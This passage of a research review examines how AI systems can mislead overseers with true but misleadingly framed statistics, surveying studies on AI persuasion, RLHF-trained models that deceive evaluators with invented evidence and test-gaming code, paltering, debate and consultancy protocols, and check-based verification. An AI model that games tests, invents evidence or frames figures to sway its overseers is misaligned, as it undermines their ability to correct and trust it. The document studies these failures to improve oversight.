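When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect an overseer who approves a code change on the day they read the report.

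### False statements and misleading ones

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 reasoning questions with right answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Having right answers makes it possible to tell whether a persuader led someone into error, which is hard to do with political questions because they rarely have one. Participants answered, discussed some of the questions with an advisor, and could then change their answers. The advisor argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong.

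In the experiment comparing GPT-5 with human advisors, GPT-5 got people to agree in 83% of conversations and the humans in 65%. On the last question of the session, the humans were clearly more successful with a true answer (65%) than with a false one (33%). GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with a true answer and 63% with a false one, a difference that could be due to chance.

Jones and colleagues then had another model label 3,563 conversations from their four experiments. The AI advisors made false statements in 51% of their conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. When they had to defend a wrong answer, the figures were 94% and 68%. Human advisors made false statements about as often (49%) and misleading ones less often (25%).

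The AI advisors very rarely misled with true statements alone. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained a misleading statement without a false one. This does not fit the prediction that a presenter would choose among true formats, but that prediction assumes the presenter cannot or will not lie. These advisors had no reason to avoid lying, because nobody checked their claims during the conversation or penalised falsehoods. It is also hard to argue for a wrong answer in physics without saying something untrue. A system that expects a fact-check might behave differently, but these experiments did not test that. When defending wrong answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations and the older GPT-4.5 in 66%, while both made false statements in nearly all.

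The odds that an AI advisor won someone over were also about 1.5 times as high in conversations that contained a misleading statement, and this link held after the researchers controlled for other tactics. Of the tactics they labelled, only flattery did as well. But the link with misleading statements disappeared when they looked only at the advisor's opening message, so it may partly reflect how the conversation was already going.

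Misleading statements are harder to detect than false ones. Jones and colleagues had two researchers label 140 conversations independently and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.36 for misleading statements and at least 0.48 for every other category. If careful readers can't agree on which statements mislead, developers can't say how often an automated detector is right. Developers could instead measure what readers believe after seeing a statement, without asking raters to label it.

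For now, ordinary fact-checking would help a lot. By these figures, about 96% of the conversations with a misleading statement also contained a false one, so a perfect fact-checker would have flagged them anyway. But it would miss a presenter that had learned to mislead without saying anything false, and a developer who punished only false statements might teach a system to do that.

Experience with an advisor helped people only if they found out the right answers. In one of the experiments, some people saw the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, an AI that had always been wrong still persuaded 21%, while an AI that had always been right persuaded 67%. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Code reviewers get similar feedback when a change they approved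 later breaks something, but many faults surface late or not at all.

### Where numbers come in

A checkable claim can be a statistic, a date, a name or an event, and none of these experiments reports the effect of statistics alone. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) came somewhat closer in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. Their 304 participants judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response, which varied in detail and confidence. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. However, the detailed responses differed from the others in citations and facts as well as statistics, so the statistics may have contributed a lot or nothing.

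An overseer facing a persuasive AI system will probably receive many figures, each in a format the system chose. It is less clear how the number of figures would change the effect of format. A reader with 23 seconds per claim has little time to work out a predictive value from three percentages, so the choice of format would matter more. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Readers who do this would pay little attention to how any one number is presented.

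A presenter could exploit that habit without any new evidence. One table of four counts can supply the claims "the check catches 80% of faults", "the check is right on 90.3% of changes" and "a flagged change is about 35 times as likely to be faulty as an unflagged one". A reader who counts claims would credit the presenter with three findings from the same test. No one in these studies tried this, so its effect on readers is a guess.

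### Training on approval

The systems in these persuasion experiments were instructed to persuade. A system can also learn to mislead when its developers only want it to be helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. This can reward the first model for answers that merely sound right.

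Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with two small models that are now long outdated. One answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and the researchers compared the evaluators' verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF training.

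| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled evaluators far less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior. The models trained on the flawed reward quoted selectively, invented more plausible evidence, and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests evaluators thought of. In one case a model backed its answer with invented statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". A fact-check could catch this, but the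 case shows that readers who don't check figures can be persuaded by them.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later looked at true statements as well as false ones. They studied small Llama models trained with RLHF to satisfy users of an imaginary online shop. When the models had information that the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, they falsely described it as having that feature 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. After training, what the models told customers depended less on their own probability estimates, which the researchers measured separately. Those estimates had not become much less accurate.

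Liang and colleagues also tracked paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risks. Training for customer satisfaction increased paltering by 57.8% in the shop, the largest increase among the four kinds of misleading language they measured, but by only about 8% in a broader set of scenarios. Training also made paltering the most harmful of the four kinds. A response with paltering lowered the researchers' score for how good a customer's purchase was by 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, while the effect of unsupported claims stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

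An AI judge did the labelling and mostly agreed with the majority of human raters, but the human raters agreed very little with each other (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Jones and colleagues had the same problem a year later with different conversations and raters.

Human approval can be a poor training signal even when nobody is trying to win it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. In tests on reward models, between a sixth and a third of the training labels had to be wrong before the reward signal lost half its strength, yet the standard accuracy measure hardly changed. A developer who watched only that measure could miss many approvals that reflect presentation more than quality.

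### True fragments and one-sided verdicts

AI overseers also draw conclusions that true evidence doesn't support. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of true posts about six news events. The posts suggested rumours that none of them established. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. None of the models tested were current frontier models, and the newest was Claude 4.5 Haiku.

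Some of the errors involved numbers. Reports of hostages in a Sydney café siege appeared next to a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages, although nothing in the evidence showed that everyone counted was a hostage. An overseer makes a similar mistake if it applies the hastier project's counts to its own codebase.

Adding reviewers did not solve the problem. When five copies of a model voted, they still accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate AI judge that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but not those that most of the voters make. All five copies had read the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence.

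Hu and colleagues tested a defence that checks whether any single post directly supports the claim. If none does, the model gets a warning, and it can answer "uncertain" as well as "true" or "false". Across four models, the share of correct decisions rose by 11 to 29 percentage points, or by 6 to 14 points when the researchers replaced real names with fictional ones and rewrote the posts.

Those gains look smaller when compared with a model that never accepts a claim. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and rejecting a rumour or answering "uncertain" to it counted as correct, so such a model would have scored 66%. With the defence, the four models scored 68% to 77% on the versions with fictional names and lower on the originals. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models accepting fewer claims overall rather than getting better at telling which ones are true.

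The check also works poorly on conclusions that rest on several facts. It found direct support for only 39% of the true claims. The predictive value of a flag depends on two facts, "8 faulty changes flagged" and "95 sound changes flagged". An honest report that gave both but didn't state the result, 8 in 103, could set off the warning.

AI judges sometimes report only one side of the evidence even when they are shown both. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges claims for which a benchmark lists both supporting and opposing evidence. The judges could answer "conflicting", and their instructions explained when to do so and gave three examples. A panel of three models still chose a side on 19% of the 150 claims, and four newer judges did so on 21% to 48%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence opposed this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung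 patients who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

In a separate session, Xu asked the judges only whether the evidence had two sides. The two judges whose answers were reliable enough to use recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier chosen a side. An overseer that can recognise mixed evidence may therefore still give a one-sided verdict. The judges also tended to choose a side when the evidence was insufficient. The exact rates are uncertain because nobody has independently checked the benchmark's "conflicting" labels.

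### What warnings achieve

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to protect them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy with facts and evidence. They used 60 issues on which earlier chatbots had been fairly persuasive.

| Notice | Average change of opinion, in points out of 100 |
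|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Label saying that the content is AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label added little, since at least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the aim cut the effect by half. It also led people to argue back more and rate the conversation as more manipulative. The notice quoted the side the chatbot would take, its method and its orders to hide its purpose, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

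Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a more general warning, a few sentences long. Before the conversation, some of their 3,208 American participants read that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%), with no detectable fall in their overall trust in AI.

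In one of the experiments, some participants also learned which way the AI would argue, but this protected them no better than the general warning did. That is encouraging for overseers, who often don't know which verdict a system is arguing toward and so could not be told in advance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that such notices are limited by what the people who deploy the system choose to report.

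Both experiments used political opinions, so they can't show whether warned readers became better at telling sound arguments from misleading ones (better discrimination, in signal detection terms) or merely harder to persuade (a shifted criterion). Suppose a warning makes a code reviewer give an honest flag half its proper weight, using a likelihood ratio of about 4.2 instead of 8.3. The reviewer will then put the chance of a fault at 4% instead of 7.8%. If the project blocks anything above 5%, the reviewer will approve a change that should be blocked on the evidence.

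## Does it help if an opponent can restate the numbers?

A warning can make a reader discount honest figures along with misleading ones. An opponent can target only the misleading ones. If one system writes that a flagged change is "35 times as likely" to be faulty as an unflagged one, a second system can answer that only 8 of the 103 flagged changes are faulty. The overseer then has the figure that the decision depends on. They also know which verdict each side wants, which is hard to tell when only one system presents the evidence.

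A restatement helps only if the opponent notices that "35 times" will mislead, which a weaker system or a copy of the first system may not do. The opponent also needs an incentive to correct the mistake, and one that is rewarded for winning has that incentive only when the correct figure helps its side. The correction has to be short enough for a busy overseer to follow, and the overseer has to recognise that "8 in 103", rather than "35 times", answers the question.

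That last condition may be harder to meet for a misleading format than for a lie. Michael and colleagues describe the usual case for debate as assuming that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But "35 times" is true, so the opponent can't refute it and can only offer another true statement and explain why that one matters more.

### Stories the judge has not read

The first clear success for debate came from an experiment that hid most of the evidence from judges. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. Only the speakers could read the full story, and in debates they showed judges about 3.5% of it.

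When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed the argument 40% of the time, often because the consultant had withheld the key evidence. In debates, the opponent had read the same story and could quote a passage that the other debater hid.

Debate also had failures, some of which match the conditions above. In 46% of the judges' mistakes, the honest debater did not use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could reply. These categories overlap, and each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes.

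*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of story but had language models argue. For each argument, the strongest speaker wrote 16 versions, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies had the same 900-word limit.

| Speakers | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
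|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 76% | 54% |

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time without help, and their AI judges 48%. AI judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because persuasiveness in debates helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side.

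The second row of the table is the exception, because an opponent adds little when the presenter is already easy to catch. GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' study was a poor debater, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

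### When the judge can see all the evidence

Unlike these judges, an overseer who has a full table of counts and a misleading summary has nothing hidden from them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks that included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were either weaker models or Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

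Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues warn that this is a low bar because their consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with a judge who answers alone is a harder test. Debate did better when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but its advantage was small or absent on the other tasks.

This suggests that much of debate's benefit comes from giving the judge missing evidence. If so, an opponent should help most when a presenter has left out the 95 false alarms, and less when the report gives every count but emphasizes "35 times". This is an inference, because none of the nine tasks varied the wording of a statistic.

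Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as an AI system normally does. Judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges accepted far fewer of the wrong answers but also rejected slightly more of the right ones.

Later work clarifies when an opponent helps a judge who can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic that was free to agree assessed each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and had no detectable effect in the other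 two. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence seemed to make the judge do less of its own work. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A judge like that might treat "8 in 103" as the opponent's opinion and never look at the table. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's checking from those of general ability.

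One critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument rarely changed a verdict. This is encouraging for restating the numbers, because an opponent can make that correction in one sentence.

### Judges who already have an answer in mind

Michael and colleagues' judges began with no strong opinion. But an overseer reviewing an AI system's report has usually seen its conclusion first, and may have good reason to think the system is mostly right. *Confirmation bias* tested people in that position. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers in the UK each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to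 help them test its answer.

GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People without the list finished at 74% and people with it at 73%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it, and took that as support. The list may have failed partly because it was mediocre. Experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions for GPT-4's wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

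Both groups used a form of open consultancy, because GPT-4 chose its own answers. The researchers knew of no published test in which any protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model.

They also questioned an earlier success reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), where people who chatted with an unreliable model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions in that data, people did best when they did not chat. Conversations averaged 4.5 turns when the final answer was correct and 5.6 when it was wrong. People may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything the person does.

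*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studied judges who started out wrong. About half of its human judges held a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 then argued both sides of a narrower question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while in consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports debate, but the debate group started lower and finished only about 9 points above the consultancy group. With groups of this size, that gap could be due to chance.

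For AI judges, the researchers wrote the mistaken belief into the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 4% to 20% after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. With a consultant instead of a debate, Sonnet rose from 11% to 21%. The prompt told the models both to hold the belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model handled mixed instructions.

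### Do opposed framings cancel out?

An overseer who reads two conflicting figures might average them. Suppose the overseer takes "35 times" to mean a 35% chance of a fault and "8 in 103" to mean 8%. The average is about 21%, nearly three times the correct figure. Averaging gives the right answer only if the two sides mislead by equal amounts in opposite directions, so an honest opponent who gives the exact number would lose influence to a presenter who exaggerates. The overseer therefore has to choose one of the two figures.

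Koehler's mock jurors who read both wordings of a DNA match gave estimates that fell, on average, between those of jurors who read only one. They may have blended the two wordings, or some may have followed one side and some the other.

Opposite errors don't always cancel out. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people who accepted both the prosecution's error and the defence's voted guilty almost as rarely as those who accepted only the defence's. This is only a correlation, but it fits the Delaware mock trial, in which jurors heard both sides and still made more errors that helped the defence than the prosecution.

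Real opponents may also have no reason to give the correct figure. A defence lawyer who answers "one chance in 100" with "10,000 people in the city" is accurate, but invites the jury to ignore the evidence. An AI opponent that wants a flagged change approved could say that only 8 in 1,000 changes are both flagged and faulty, instead of saying that 8 in 103 flagged changes are faulty. The first system would then have a reason to point out that only 103 changes were flagged. The correct figure might come out eventually, but only if the exchange lasts long enough and the overseer can recognise it.

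An earlier experiment in *Confirmation bias* comes closest to testing whether opposing arguments help or merely confuse. Its 192 participants each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half first read arguments for both answers. On average, participants multiplied their odds on the model's preferred answer by about 3 if they had read the arguments and by about 5 if they had not.

Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. It did not clearly improve overall accuracy, and it made people's stated probabilities less accurate, as measured by the Brier score. The arguments may have changed how readily people trusted the model without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

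None of the debate experiments gave a judge two true statistics about the same test and asked which one to use. They used stories, general knowledge, science questions, mathematics and code. In most of them, one side had to defend a false answer, but in a dispute over how to present a statistic, both sides' statements can be true.

### Counting only the checks that pass

An overseer can give argument no weight instead of adding an opponent. In the model that Zhang and colleagues proposed in September 2026, only passed checks count towards acceptance. They treat the conversation as an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science in which a weak verifier tests a powerful prover. Each check must have a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the system writes. One failed check ends the review with a rejection.

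In their example, an organiser reviews a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement before the conversation starts, then repeatedly draws one at random and compares it with the original records. If 1 of 100 requirements fails, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it.

The same method could test a list of the 103 flagged changes, each marked "faulty" or "sound". Suppose the overseer wants to catch any list in which at least 10% of the entries are wrong. They draw an entry at random, investigate that change, put the entry back and draw again. A bad list passes one check at most 90% of the time. If the draws are independent, the chance of passing *n* checks is at most 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

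- 10 checks: 35%
- 20 checks: 12%
- 29 checks: 4.7%

So 29 checks are enough to keep the risk of accepting a bad list below 5%.

The calculation fails if the checks share a weakness. If the overseer keeps inspecting the same entry, 29 checks are worth no more than one, and a bad list can still pass 90% of the time. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance that the records used for checking contain the same mistakes as the list. Every check passes in those cases, so the risk stays at 20% or more however many checks the overseer makes.

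Zhang and colleagues' guarantee requires the limit on false passes to hold at every step, whatever happened earlier in the conversation, though it does not strictly require independence. The limit can fail if a system's answers steer the overseer towards harmless entries. They address this by reserving a fixed share of the checks for random draws. If each check has a 50% chance of being a random draw, and the other checks might catch nothing, a bad list can pass each check 95% of the time, so the overseer needs 59 checks instead of 29.

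Human error is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the overseer carries out each check correctly only 90% of the time, and a botched check might pass a false entry. Getting the risk below 5% then takes 32 checks. But a botched check might also fail a correct entry, so in the worst case an accurate list has only about a 3% chance of passing all 32. To guarantee that accurate lists pass 29 checks at least 90% of the time, the overseer would have to carry out each check correctly about 99.6% of the time.

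Nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but the questioner did not follow the prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the correct first answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed, and 15% of the wrong ones. On a harder set, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

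Passing a check also supports only the claim that was checked. Every count behind "35 times as likely" is correct, so that statement would pass any number of comparisons with the records. The overseer has to choose the claim that matters before the checks begin, for example that no more than 10% of flagged changes are faulty. Even then, the format can still cause errors. Zhang and colleagues note that their limits must hold even against a system that gives accurate answers but arranges them so that the person is more likely to get the check wrong.

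## What should an AI system's evidence report contain, and who should control its format?

A presenter must control the format to mislead an overseer by how it arranges accurate answers. The overseer could take away that control by choosing the format itself, using a template written in advance, or having a separate program rewrite the figures. Each option still leaves a dishonest presenter some way to mislead the overseer.

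| Who controls the format | What a dishonest presenter can still do |
|---|---|
| The presenter | Pick whichever true statement moves the overseer furthest |
| The overseer | Give a literal answer to a badly chosen question, or answer a good one with counts from another codebase |
| A fixed template | Fill in every line truthfully for a convenient group of changes, or run many checks and report one |
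| A separate program | Supply a true figure that still misleads after rewriting, or withhold the counts the program needs |

A presenter free to choose among the six true statements about the code check could shift a hurried overseer's judgment by nearly 90 percentage points. If someone else fixes the format in advance, the presenter can influence the overseer only through the figures.

Overseers know what they have to decide, which is a reason to let them choose the format, but people don't always pick the format they read best, as Bradley and colleagues found with icon grids. Overseers also have to know what to ask for. Someone who asks "How accurate is the check?" will learn that it is right on 90.3% of changes, which is a true answer but the wrong number for the decision.

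A program that rewrites figures in a standard form has a similar weakness. This kind of rewriting, called canonicalization, nearly eliminated the effect of gain and loss wording in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But it would turn the accuracy figure into "right on 90.3% of changes and wrong on 9.7%", and a hurried reader could still conclude that a flagged change is 90% likely to be faulty.

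If the program also had the number of faulty changes, 10 of the 1,000, it could calculate a range for the predictive value. A check that is right on 903 changes raised 87 false alarms if it caught none of the faults and 97 if it caught all 10, so the predictive value is between zero and 9.3% (10 of 107). The program could print that range and note that the presenter had not supplied the counts needed for the exact value. With access to the project's log, it could calculate that value, 8 in 103.

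Combining three arrangements looks most promising: the overseer's organisation writes the template before anyone knows the results, a simple program fills in the counts from the log, and the presenter can add comments underneath. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements when the presenter is an AI, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning and on experience in other fields.

### Rules for drug companies and forensic experts

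Drug labels in the United States show that important uncertainties can be left out when an interested party fills in someone else's template. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), companies draft the labels in a standard 17-section format, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews and approves them. Yet labels for new cancer drugs reported fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had identified as important to the approval. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of a new dose of the dementia drug donepezil. The FDA's medical and statistical reviewers had recommended against approving it, but doctors could not learn this from the label.

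For advertisements aimed at patients, FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023) contains advice against many of the tricks described earlier. Companies that use numbers should:

- give the result for the control group as well as for the drug
- put absolute figures next to relative ones, with equal prominence
- keep to one numerical format, and to one denominator for counts
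- avoid playing down a serious risk, as in "only 2% of patients"
- draw charts to scale and show the whole group, not just the people affected.

For example, a company whose drug lowers the risk of stroke from 2% to 1% can advertise a 50% reduction but should put the 2% and 1% figures beside it.

FDA still lists the document as final guidance, but its recommendations are not binding. They apply only to companies that choose to give numbers, and the agency notes that they do not determine whether an advertisement is misleading. The underlying law is binding, and it requires advertisements to be truthful, balanced and not misleading, and to reveal material facts.

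The advice also doesn't fit diagnostic evidence well. A report that the check flags 80% of faulty changes and 9.6% of sound ones would satisfy most of these recommendations, because it gives absolute figures for both groups in the same format, but it would omit the base rate.

Forensic standards apply to experts whose evidence usually helps one side. Morrison and colleagues list the international forensic science standard ISO 21043-4:2025 among the publications that advocate putting likelihood ratios into words, either alongside the numbers or instead of them. A published scale of phrases limits an expert's choice of words but discards information. On the European scale, "moderate support" covers likelihood ratios from 10 to 100, so ratios of 11 and 99 get the same phrase. If 1% of changes are faulty, a ratio of 11 raises the probability of a fault to 10%, while a ratio of 99 raises it to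 50%.

Under the European guideline, experts should settle on a number first and then look up the matching phrase. This helps only if the number is sound. In one study that Morrison and colleagues cite, handwriting examiners who estimated how common certain features were erred by an average of 20 percentage points.

### Do better formats change decisions?

Schwartz and Woloshin designed the Drug Facts Box so that drug companies would not control the summary of evidence on their own drugs. The box is a one-page table of how often each benefit and harm occurred with and without the drug. Most of the figures come from FDA's review documents, which cover the main trials but often run to hundreds of pages. Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook on which trials and outcomes to include, and seven FDA reviewers tried it out. Schwartz and Woloshin hoped that reviewers would eventually write a box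 for every new drug.

One box covers aripiprazole, an antipsychotic that doctors add to antidepressants. Compared with placebo, an additional 11% of patients had a clinically important response, and an additional 21% developed akathisia, a severe restlessness. The journal articles about the same trials called the drug well tolerated and used graphs with severely truncated axes. One axis showed only 10 points of a 60-point scale.

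The table shows the main experimental results. The heart-attack result comes from Dartmouth Medicine, a magazine that reported on the trials, and the rest come from Schwartz and Woloshin.

| What people had to do | What differed | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better of two heartburn drugs | Facts box in the advertisement | 68% | 31% |
| Say how much a drug reduced the risk of heart attack | Facts box in the advertisement | 72% | 9% |
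| Choose a drug that prevented heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol | Short explanation of what the evidence lacked | 71% | 59% |
| Choose an older drug over an equally effective new one | Short explanation of what the evidence lacked | 53% | 34% |

Much of the improvement from the boxes may come from supplying numbers at all, so the large effects don't show that a table is the best format. Standard advertisements rarely say how well a drug works, and Schwartz and Woloshin had found data on benefits in only 13% of those in popular magazines. *Risk communication in tables versus text* raises the same objection, noting that most studies of fact boxes had no comparison text with the same content. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* reports that a guideline on health information found only two small trials comparing fact boxes with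 other formats, and made no clear recommendation.

The explanations are a more specific test because they add a few sentences about the limits of the evidence. That experiment had 2,944 participants but, like the others, it used survey choices rather than real prescriptions. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a financial interest as founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

Better comprehension doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 1,397 adults. Participants understood two one-page designs better than FDA's four-page Medication Guide, but the shorter designs didn't make them better at applying the information to a decision.

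### Do rules change what presenters do?

There is less evidence on how drug companies behave in practice. Wang and colleagues report that drug advertisements still rarely quantify benefits, and tend to exaggerate them when they do. They do not compare advertisements from before and after the 2023 guidance, so the guidance's effect is unknown. A company can also avoid the guidance by describing benefits only in words.

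Enforcement of US drug advertising rules was limited until September 2025, when the government announced a crackdown. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) counts more than 40 untitled letters, which are milder than warning letters, in 2025 and 2026, compared with five in 2024. Hogan Lovells' *FDA targets direct to consumer prescription drug advertising* counts more than 50 in September 2025 alone. The totals conflict, but both law firms describe a surge. The main objections included distracting images and played-down risks. The letters show that the regulator became more active, but they don't show whether companies changed how they present numbers.

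Requiring more information can backfire. The FDA planned to propose a rule in December 2026 that would require television and radio advertisements to include a full summary of side effects, contraindications and effectiveness. Latham & Watkins expects this could make them too long to be practical. In an audit of 185 FDA-approved Medication Guides, the average length was 1,923 words, and the auditors rated only one guide suitable. In a test with 449 patients, average comprehension was 52.7%.

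Voluntary standards have a mixed record even among presenters with little reason to mislead. Richter, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?*, examined 198 Dutch decision aids that met the basic criteria of an international standard. Of these, 152 used absolute rather than relative risks, and 126 of the 153 that gave counts kept to one denominator. Only 10 worded the same risk both positively and negatively, although the researchers did not count icon arrays that showed both outcomes without explicitly stating both. The study did not compare these aids with any outside the standard, so we can't tell from these figures whether the standard changed anything.

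### A template for the code check

None of these rules suits an AI system's report unchanged, but parts of them can be combined with the experiments on number formats. Suppose a project's log of its last 1,000 changes shows which ones the check flagged and which turned out to be faulty, and the check has now flagged a new change. The last column shows whether the evidence for each item comes from people or AI judges, or whether researchers have only argued for it.

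| Item | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Should an engineer review this change before it is merged? | Tested on people, as part of a whole text |
| Reference group and base rate | The last 1,000 changes to this codebase, of which 10 were faulty | Tested on people |
| Counts with one denominator | Of 1,000 changes, 8 were faulty and flagged, 95 sound and flagged, 2 faulty and unflagged, and 895 sound and unflagged | Tested on people |
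| Both outcomes | Of the 103 flagged changes, 8 were faulty and 95 were sound | Tested on AI judges, for consistency only |
| Absolute before relative | 7.8% of flagged changes were faulty, compared with 0.2% of unflagged ones (35 times as many) | Absolute figures tested on people; the order only argued for |
| Uncertainty | The 7.8% rests on 8 faults, and the true figure could plausibly be between 4% and 15% | Tested on people for its effect on trust; only argued for as a help with decisions |
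| What was left out | Severity of the 8 faults: not recorded. Other checks run on this change: not supplied | Tested on people in a related form |
| Raw data | The full log, in which the overseer can open any entry | Tested on AI judges, with documents instead of logs |

*Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, a 2025 trial with 311 women, supports naming the decision. Women who read a text built around the decisions a user faces had an average comprehension score of 6.34, compared with 5.40 for the FDA's text and 5.50 for a vendor's. The FDA's text was no easier to understand than the vendor's, so taking control of the format away from an interested party is not enough by itself. The trial compared whole texts, so it can't show how much a single line about the decision would help.

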